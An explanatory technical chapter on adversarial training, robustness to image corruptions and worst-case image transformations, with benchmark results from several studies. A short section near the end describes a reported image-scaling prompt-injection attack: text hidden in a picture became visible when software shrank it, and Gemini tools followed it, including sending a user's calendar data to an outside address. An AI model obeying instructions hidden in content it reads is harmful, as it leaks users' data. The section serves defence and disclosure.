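Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks recomputed against it as it trains, is the main way to make the network itself harder to attack. Most photographs are never attacked but are compressed, blurred or poorly lit, so it matters whether the training helps with those changes too. Published results range from a gain of about nine percentage points on corrupted images to a loss of ten. Much of the difference comes from how large the attacks used in training are allowed to be, and from averaging over many types of corruption when the training improves results on some and worsens them on others.

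### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training solves

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

This has the same form as the problem that Huang and colleagues set, with an attack on each image as the inner maximum and ordinary training on the results as the outer minimum. The training software works through the images in small batches:

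1. Compute a perturbation for each image with FGSM or several steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. Calculate the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed after each adjustment because an attack computed on the old weights may no longer work. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so training with FGSM takes about twice as long as usual, and training with ten-step PGD about eleven times as long.

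The four-pixel images from the opening section show how this can lower clean accuracy. Suppose smudging has erased the line from a tenth of them, half of which had vertical lines and half horizontal, leaving only the slight difference in brightness. A classifier that relies on brightness labels every clean image correctly. It also withstands every attack with ε = 0.03, because each image is 0.05 from the boundary, so training with that budget gives no reason to change it.

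With ε = 0.1, an attacker can reverse the difference in brightness and fool this classifier on every image. Training now favours a classifier that detects the line and outputs "vertical" when it finds none. That classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy by five points because training no longer favours using brightness, a useful but fragile clue.

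Real networks can lose more. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a clean accuracy of 96.3% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 87.3% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network therefore has to lose nine points less on corrupted images to match the ordinary one.

### Early results in both directions

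Adversarial logit pairing gave early evidence that a defence against attacks can also help with ordinary image changes. It trains a network on attacked images and penalises differences between its logits for the clean and attacked versions. Engstrom and co-workers had bypassed it in 2018, but Hendrycks and Dietterich still found that it lowered a ResNet-50's mean flip probability by 41% on a small-scale version of ImageNet-P. For example, a network that had changed its label in 10% of comparisons would now do so in about 6%.

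The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes. The result is plausible because the penalty resembles the one in stability training, although steadier predictions are not necessarily more accurate.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad classes, such as "bird" and "fish", and tested them on ten ordinary image changes. Their robustness score is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The average score was 0.85 for both the ordinary network and one trained on PGD examples.

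The averages are equal, but PGD training changed the scores for individual image changes substantially. It raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, and lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 for brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 for translation. If the two kinds of robustness were independent, each score would have stayed roughly the same. The gains and losses happened to cancel out in the average, and a benchmark with more types of noise and fewer geometric changes would have shown a gain. The scores are also divided by clean accuracy, so they don't show any loss on clean images.

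The evidence for independence is much better when networks are trained on ordinary changes and tested on attacks. Laugros and colleagues trained another network on all ten ordinary changes, which raised its average score on them to 0.97. Under a white-box PGD attack, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

The most discouraging results came in 2020 from Rusak, Schott and colleagues, who tested publicly available adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 29.1% accurate, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Adversarial training did especially badly on fog and low contrast.

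The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was already less accurate on clean images, at 60.5% instead of 76.1%. On corrupted images, it kept 48% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 52%. If it had also kept 52%, it would have scored about 31%, so roughly eight of the ten points by which it trailed the ordinary network reflect its lower accuracy in general.

### The effect of the training budget

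These studies used networks trained with a single budget or a fixed range of budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the budget in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to CIFAR-10 images. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6%. Adversarial training raised it to 82.7% with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, but lowered it to 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255.

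The next table shows how accuracy, in per cent, changed with the L2 budget used in training.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
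| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 types | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

A budget of 0.1 gave the best average, with clean accuracy at 93.6%, only 1.5 points below the ordinary network's. The conventional L2 budget of 0.5 helped less on average. No single budget suited every corruption. Accuracy peaked at 0.05 on frost and at 0.5 on impulse noise, while accuracy on fog and low contrast fell even at 0.01.

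Training against such small changes helps even though JPEG compression moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average L2 distance of 1.6 to 2.4, depending on severity, which is at least 16 times the best budget. A small worst-case margin can protect against much larger changes that aren't optimised to cause errors. By the formula for noise given earlier, a flat boundary only 0.1 away is enough to keep errors down to 1% under random noise of length 2.4. Compression isn't random noise, so this makes the result plausible without fully explaining it.

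A network trained on random noise may not learn to handle changes smaller than those used in training. Nearly all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the original, so few training images are closer to it. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy copies had a lower loss at roughly its training noise level than at weaker levels. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%, which rose to 85.0% when they mixed in an equal number of clean images and retuned the noise level. Adversarial training avoided this problem because its inner search covers the whole region within the budget.

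The 85.0% is higher than the best result for ordinary adversarial training, though the comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. The full version of AugMix, which uses no attacks, reached 88.6%. Kireev's team raised this to 89.6% by adding a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the values inside the network as well as the pixels. Adversarial training is therefore a good baseline for corruptions and a useful supplement to other methods, but not the best single method.

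It also made the networks less overconfident. With the 1/255 budget, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points. This matters for programs that act only on labels above a confidence threshold.

### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven results by describing images as sums of waves. JPEG does this for blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the Fourier transform does it for the whole picture. Low frequencies are broad shifts from light to dark, and high frequencies are fine texture and sharp edges. Most of a natural photograph's energy, the sum of the squared wave strengths, is in the low frequencies.

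A corruption adds or removes waves too. If C(X) is the corrupted version of an image X, and H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, the corruption's high-frequency share is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Blur mostly removes fine detail, so it also mainly changes the high frequencies. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

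On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise training both raised accuracy most on corruptions with a large share of high-frequency content, and tended to lower it on corruptions with a small share. Yin's team suggest that both methods teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to fog and low contrast because they disturb those patterns.

They tested this by adding one wave at a time to the images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were much more accurate than it at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise of fixed length, restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the others.

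In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with the fine detail filtered out, using no attacks or added noise. Its accuracy on glass blur was 87.7%, compared with 56.8% for the ordinary network. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on fog (81.9% compared with 90.0%) and on low contrast (69.2% compared with 82.3%). Making a network rely on broad patterns is therefore enough to produce most of the effect that adversarial training has on these image changes.

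One experiment by Yin and colleagues counts against the simple version of this account, in which only frequency matters. Training a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest, although the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not broad patterns, because photographs carry so much of their information in those patterns. Real fog also has a structure that random noise lacks, even when the two match in frequency.

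The explanation may also vary between networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture. Yin's team ran their frequency tests of adversarial training only on CIFAR-10, although Rusak's results for fog and low contrast suggest a similar pattern on ImageNet.

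Training can make a network more robust to noise without reducing its accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of ordinary image operations. They removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test. AutoAugment raised accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 78.3%, on fog from 90.0% to 94.6% and on low contrast from 82.3% to 95.3%.

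Adversarial training also changes the spatial frequencies of the perturbations. Those computed for the ordinary network had a larger share of their energy in high frequencies than photographs do, while those computed for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies. Filtering out fine detail therefore gives little protection, because an attacker can search among broad patterns instead. This is another reason to expect JPEG compression to fail as a defence.

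### How much the budget explains

The choice of budget can explain many of the conflicting results. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested existing robust networks, whose makers had chosen the budget to resist attacks. Laugros's team drew budgets at random from a range equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255, mostly well above the 1/255 that worked best on CIFAR-10-C. A large budget lowers accuracy on clean images and worsens the losses on fog and contrast, and together these losses can outweigh the gains on noise and blur.

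But networks trained with the same budget can also give different results. With a budget of 8/255, Ford's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gained almost five points on corrupted images, while Kireev's lost about one. This may be because Ford's team used a much wider network and different training settings.

The gains are also much smaller on larger images. Kireev and colleagues repeated their experiment on 100 ImageNet classes and chose the best budget for each norm. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity training and to 48.4% with L2 training. Choosing the budget well avoided the ten-point loss that Rusak's team had seen. Accuracy on paintings and other renditions of the same objects stayed at 33.2% with both norms.

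The effect of adversarial training can also depend on how severe the corruption is. On the same 100 classes, Kireev's team tested an existing network whose adversarial training limited perturbations by a measure of visual similarity. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images (71.5% against 86.6%) and on corrupted images on average, but more accurate at the highest severity (29.1% against 25.4%). The networks also differed in size, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

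Finally, the answer can depend on how researchers calculate the average. Yin's adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy on corruptions than the ordinary one, 81.0% against 77.3%, but a worse mCE, 108 against 100. For this mCE, Yin's team divided each network's error rate on a corruption by the ordinary network's instead of AlexNet's. In fog, the ordinary network's error rate was only 10.0%, so the adversarially trained network's 27.4% gave a ratio of 2.7. On impulse noise, the rate fell from 45.7% to 31.2%, a ratio of 0.68. Average accuracy counts the two changes about equally, whereas mCE gives much more weight to the one in fog.

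### Worst-case noise, and networks scored on both tests

Rusak and colleagues had more success with a restricted form of adversarial training. Their attacker chooses a type of noise instead of a perturbation for each image. A small network called a generator turns ordinary Gaussian random numbers into noise, and its weights φ set the distribution p_φ from which the noise comes. The classifier and the generator train against each other:

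min_θ max_φ E_{(x,y)∼D} E_{δ∼p_φ} [ L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The classifier is trained to lower its average loss under the current noise, and the generator is then trained to change the noise so that the loss rises again. Half of the training images stay clean. Some of the others receive noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier remains able to handle it. All the noise has the same L2 norm, so the generator can't raise the loss just by making the noise stronger.

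The learned noise lies between optimised and incidental perturbations. A search against the model shapes the noise's statistics, but each sample is random and does not depend on the picture. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median perturbation length needed to change a label was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 15.7 for the learned noise.

The training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 51.1% when the generator treated each pixel separately, and to 50.4% when it could also produce small patterns of 3 by 3 pixels. Plain Gaussian noise with a well-chosen standard deviation of 0.5 gave 49.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on searching for the worst noise. The search helped mainly on the noise corruptions, since on the other 12 corruptions training with the two versions of learned noise gave 47.7% and 47.0%, and training with Gaussian noise gave 47.1%.

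Rusak's team also attacked several of their networks with white-box methods, so these networks have scores on both kinds of test. All figures are percentages.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Attack, L2 budget 0.12 | Attack, L-infinity budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
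| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 29.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

The adversarially trained network is the most accurate of the four under attack and the least accurate on corruptions. Among the other three, networks that are more accurate on corruptions are also more accurate under attack, but the attacks were very weak. Their budget of 0.001 is about a sixteenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues ran the attacks only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to fool.

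These networks are also old. The more recent scores given earlier come from different networks for each test, the leading RobustBench networks under attack and DINOv3 on ImageNet-C. Stevinson's 2026 experiment scored the same narrowed vision transformers on both tests, but they had no adversarial training, so the results don't show whether a modern network could score highly on both.

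## Ordinary image operations chosen by an attacker

Suppose that a random rotation makes a classifier misread a photograph 5% of the time, and that each rotation succeeds or fails independently. If ten people each upload one rotated copy, the classifier still gets about 5% of uploads wrong. If one person makes ten copies and looks for one that causes an error, the probability of finding it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

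With 50 copies, the chance that at least one is misclassified is 92%. Each copy is an ordinary rotation that could have happened by accident, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor access to the model's weights. The chosen copy still counts as an optimised perturbation, as does a JPEG file picked by trying every quality setting. Researchers call this selection "worst-of-*k*", where *k* is the number of tries.

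Real errors are not independent, because some photographs are much easier to misclassify than others. Suppose the classifier misreads one photograph in ten under half of all rotations and never misreads the other nine. A single random rotation still causes an error 5% of the time, but picking the worst of ten random rotations causes an error on only about 10% of photographs.

### Rotations and shifts

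In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much further accuracy falls when an attacker selects the rotation and shift instead of leaving them to chance. They rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared one random choice, the worst of ten random choices, a grid search through 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and 200 steps of gradient search on the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way.

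| Rotation and shift | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random choice | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst of 775 on the grid | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Gradient search | 62.7 | 63.1 |

On ImageNet, a random choice lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and searching the full grid lowered it by 45. If errors had been independent across tries, ten random tries would have cut accuracy to about 12%, even after allowing for the photographs that the network gets wrong without any rotation. Accuracy was actually 47.8%, so the errors were concentrated on certain photographs.

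Gradient search did no better than a single random choice on either dataset, although it beats random choice in pixel attacks. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a search that always climbs gets stuck on a small peak nearby. But an attacker has only three numbers to choose and can try most of the possibilities. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one.

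Rotating and shifting a photograph can push part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each image so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. The grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%.

Adversarial training on pixel changes gave little or no protection. Under the grid search, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 6.0% accurate, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary one. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was only 1.2% accurate, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one.

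Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under the grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each image raised it to 69.2% and 52.8%. This training took about six times as long as ordinary training and left clean accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 76%. Adding a vote over randomly transformed copies of each test image raised the best results to 82% and 56%.

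### Twenty-four kinds of operation

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, applied worst-of-*k* selection to 24 operations, including shearing, blur, noise, brightness, snow and fog. For each operation and each photograph, they drew 50 random settings within a fixed range and kept the most damaging. They tested a ResNet-50 trained only on unaltered ImageNet images. Its accuracy was 68.4% on clean photographs and averaged 21.4% over the 24 attacks. One coarse-noise attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

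The 21.4% combines two effects. Fifty random draws nearly always include a setting close to the most severe one allowed, and a severe blur lowers accuracy even when no attacker chose it. The rest of the loss comes from finding the setting that happens to make the network misclassify a particular photograph.

Training on one operation helped against related ones but rarely against others. On ImageNet, networks trained on a single operation gained an average of 6 to 20 percentage points in accuracy against other attacks in the same group, such as other kinds of blur, but lost an average of a quarter of a point against attacks from different groups. Training on all 24 operations, with one chosen at random for each image at each step, raised average accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%.

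This training involved no search, since the network saw only one random version of each image. In a comparison on ten ImageNet classes, Sehwag and colleagues found that it worked about as well as training on the worst of ten versions, whereas Engstrom's team had found a gap of 20 points on the full ImageNet. The ten-class task is much easier, which may explain some of the disagreement. The baselines also differ, because Engstrom's ordinary network had already trained on random crops. Without crops, its accuracy under the grid search was only 16.5%, so random rotations look more useful when compared with a network trained without them.

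Training on all 24 operations gave no protection against pixel attacks. On the ten-class task, the network's accuracy was 0% under an L-infinity attack with a budget of just 2/255. The network could learn both kinds of robustness, but only by training for each. Adding pixel attacks to the training raised accuracy under those attacks to 64% and lowered accuracy under the 24 operations by only 1% to 5%.

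### Snow and compression with thousands of settings

Artificial snow gives an attacker many more settings to adjust than a rotation, which has only an angle. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-UA, a test built from attacks like the snow one. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of a visual effect, such as the intensity of each snowflake or the amount of pixelation in each block, instead of changing the pixels directly. "UA" stands for "unforeseen adversaries", because developers are not allowed to train on the attacks used in the test. The 2023 revision has 19 attacks, eight of which form the main score.

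The results look like ordinary damage, but ordinary processing could not produce many of them. The JPEG attack, for example, changes the coefficients of the compressed image individually, whereas a real encoder rounds them all by the same rule.

The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the attacks without optimising the settings, so the optimised and unoptimised versions of the same effects can be compared directly. The table shows six versions of ResNet-50. Lower is better for mCE, the error score on ImageNet-C, and higher is better for the other two.

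| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy, effects not optimised (%) | Accuracy, effects optimised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

Of the six networks, the two adversarially trained ones perform worst on ImageNet-C and on the unoptimised effects, but best on the optimised effects. The optimised and unoptimised tests use the same effects, so optimisation accounts for the change in ranking. An attack's resemblance to snow or compression is therefore a poor guide to which defence will help.

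People could still recognise most of the optimised images. In a multiple-choice test, raters chose the correct label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues note that optimisation made the snowflakes fainter, yet they did more damage than heavy random snow.

For these attacks, gradient search is far more effective than guessing. A random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search left it at 7.2%. In Engstrom's tests, ten random rotations beat 200 gradient steps, but the attacker there had only three numbers to choose. Here the attacker has thousands, so 1,000 guesses cover almost none of the possibilities.

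Training hard against one attack can make a network worse against others. In the earlier version, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored them on six attacks not used in the usual L-infinity or L2 training. For each attack, a score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained on that attack. Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale raised the score on L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average on the six others from 42.3 to 37.5. The best L2-trained network averaged 50.7, with large gains on every attack except fog.

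Some high UA2 scores may overstate robustness. The best network in the 2023 revision, a large DINOv2 model with no adversarial training, scored 27.7%. Its accuracy was 15.3% under a PGD pixel attack with a budget of 4/255, but AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced this to 0.0%. UA2 also relies on PGD, so a better search might lower the 27.7% too. The benchmark is also limited in coverage. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, points out that it uses only eight of its attacks, at three strengths, to save computation.

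### A measure between average and worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a measure with a setting, *q*, that moves gradually from one extreme to the other. For an image *x* with label *y*, it is

( E_{δ∼μ} [ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)^q ] )^{1/q},

where μ is the distribution from which the perturbations δ come and ℓ is the loss. With *q* = 1, this is the average loss. Raising each loss to a higher power gives the largest ones more weight, and as *q* grows without limit the measure approaches the worst loss that μ allows.

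Suppose one perturbation in a million gives a loss of 5 and all the others give 0.1. The measure is 0.10 for *q* = 1, 1.26 for *q* = 10 and 4.35 for *q* = 100. The rare failure has almost no effect on the average but dominates at *q* = 100.

Estimating the measure for large *q* requires a search, since random sampling would miss the perturbations that matter most. Rice and colleagues start from random perturbations and steer the sampling towards those with higher loss, using gradients where they can. They applied the method to CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. The table gives the loss, so lower values are better.

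| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest loss at *q* = 1. Its loss falls below the ordinary network's by *q* = 10 and below the noise-trained network's between *q* = 10 and *q* = 100. Somebody who wants protection against fairly rare failures, but not against a determined attacker, might therefore prefer the noise-trained network. Comparing the networks only at the two extremes of *q* would not show where that preference should change.

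For the ordinary network, the loss at *q* = 1,000 is only 28% of the loss that PGD finds, so the worst pixel changes must be extremely rare, unless the sampling missed some of them. In a separate test with small rotations, crops, flips and changes of scale, the loss rose from 0.44 at *q* = 1 to 4.89 at *q* = 1,000, which is 87% of the highest loss the researchers found. Damaging rotations and crops are common enough for a modest search to find them, which fits the success of ten random tries in Engstrom's study.

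### Training on chosen corruptions

Rusak's learned noise, described earlier, came from a restricted search for damaging corruptions. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search a much larger family. Their method, AdversarialAugment, resembles DeepAugment, which passes training images through a network that reproduces them and distorts the results by randomly altering the network's weights. AdversarialAugment instead chooses the weights to raise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the distorted images.

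Calian and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10-C and improves accuracy under norm-limited attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method therefore helps with both incidental and optimised perturbations, at least on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under attack, so improving on them does not make the method a substitute for adversarial training.

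Combining data augmentation with adversarial training can also help. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation that involves no attacks, scored 15.0% on a CIFAR-10 version of UA2. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 gave 37.3%, and the two together gave 45.1%. The combination also had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone, at 91.4% compared with 89.3%. Random augmentation and worst-case search therefore seem to teach a network partly different things. However, all of these attacks were optimised, so the scores do not measure how the combination affects performance on ordinary corruptions.

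### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

In an image-scaling attack, a picture shows one thing at full size and another after software shrinks it. These attacks, described in 2019, exploit resizing methods that ignore most of the original pixels.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that this attack worked against several deployed AI systems, including Google's Gemini command-line tool and the Gemini web interface. Shrinking the uploaded picture revealed text the user had not seen, and the model treated it as instructions. In one demonstration, the command-line tool sent data from a user's calendar to an outside address, partly because its settings allowed it to act without asking the user for confirmation. The company recommended avoiding downscaling where possible, showing users the exact picture the model receives, and requiring confirmation for sensitive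 actions.

Image-scaling attacks are hard to classify by whether somebody searched for a model's errors, because the attacker designs the picture around the resizing software, and the model may read the shrunken picture correctly. Adversarial training would not help, because the shrunken picture does contain the hidden text. Hiding content this way is much harder when the software averages over all the original pixels.

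### Two kinds, or a scale?

There is a good argument for dividing perturbations into two kinds, according to whether someone selects the image changes. The average error rate predicts how many images will fail only if nobody does. With selection, even ten tries can raise the failure rate well above that average. An engineer can often tell whether anyone has both a motive and an opportunity to select the changes.

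The results look more like a scale. ImageNet accuracy in Engstrom's tests was 63% with one try, 48% with ten and 31% with 775, with no natural cutoff. In Rice's tests, the adversarially trained network overtook the other two at different values of *q*, so even the point where a different defence becomes preferable depends on the networks compared.

But a better unit for such a scale is how rarely an equally damaging change would occur by chance among changes of the same type. Computation is a poor measure because ten random rotations did more damage than 200 gradient steps, while 1,000 random tries on ImageNet-UA did much less than a gradient search. The worst of ten rotations is only slightly unusual, whereas a successful pixel attack within a small perturbation limit is extraordinarily rare. A picture that reveals a legible instruction when it is shrunk also belongs at the strong end, even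 if its maker never used the model.

The distinction between incidental changes and optimised attacks is better treated as a scale, with unselected changes at one end. Where a change falls on the scale depends on its type and on how often each setting occurs in practice. Anyone claiming that a network withstands "worst-case rotations" therefore needs to specify the range of angles, the number of tries and the search method.
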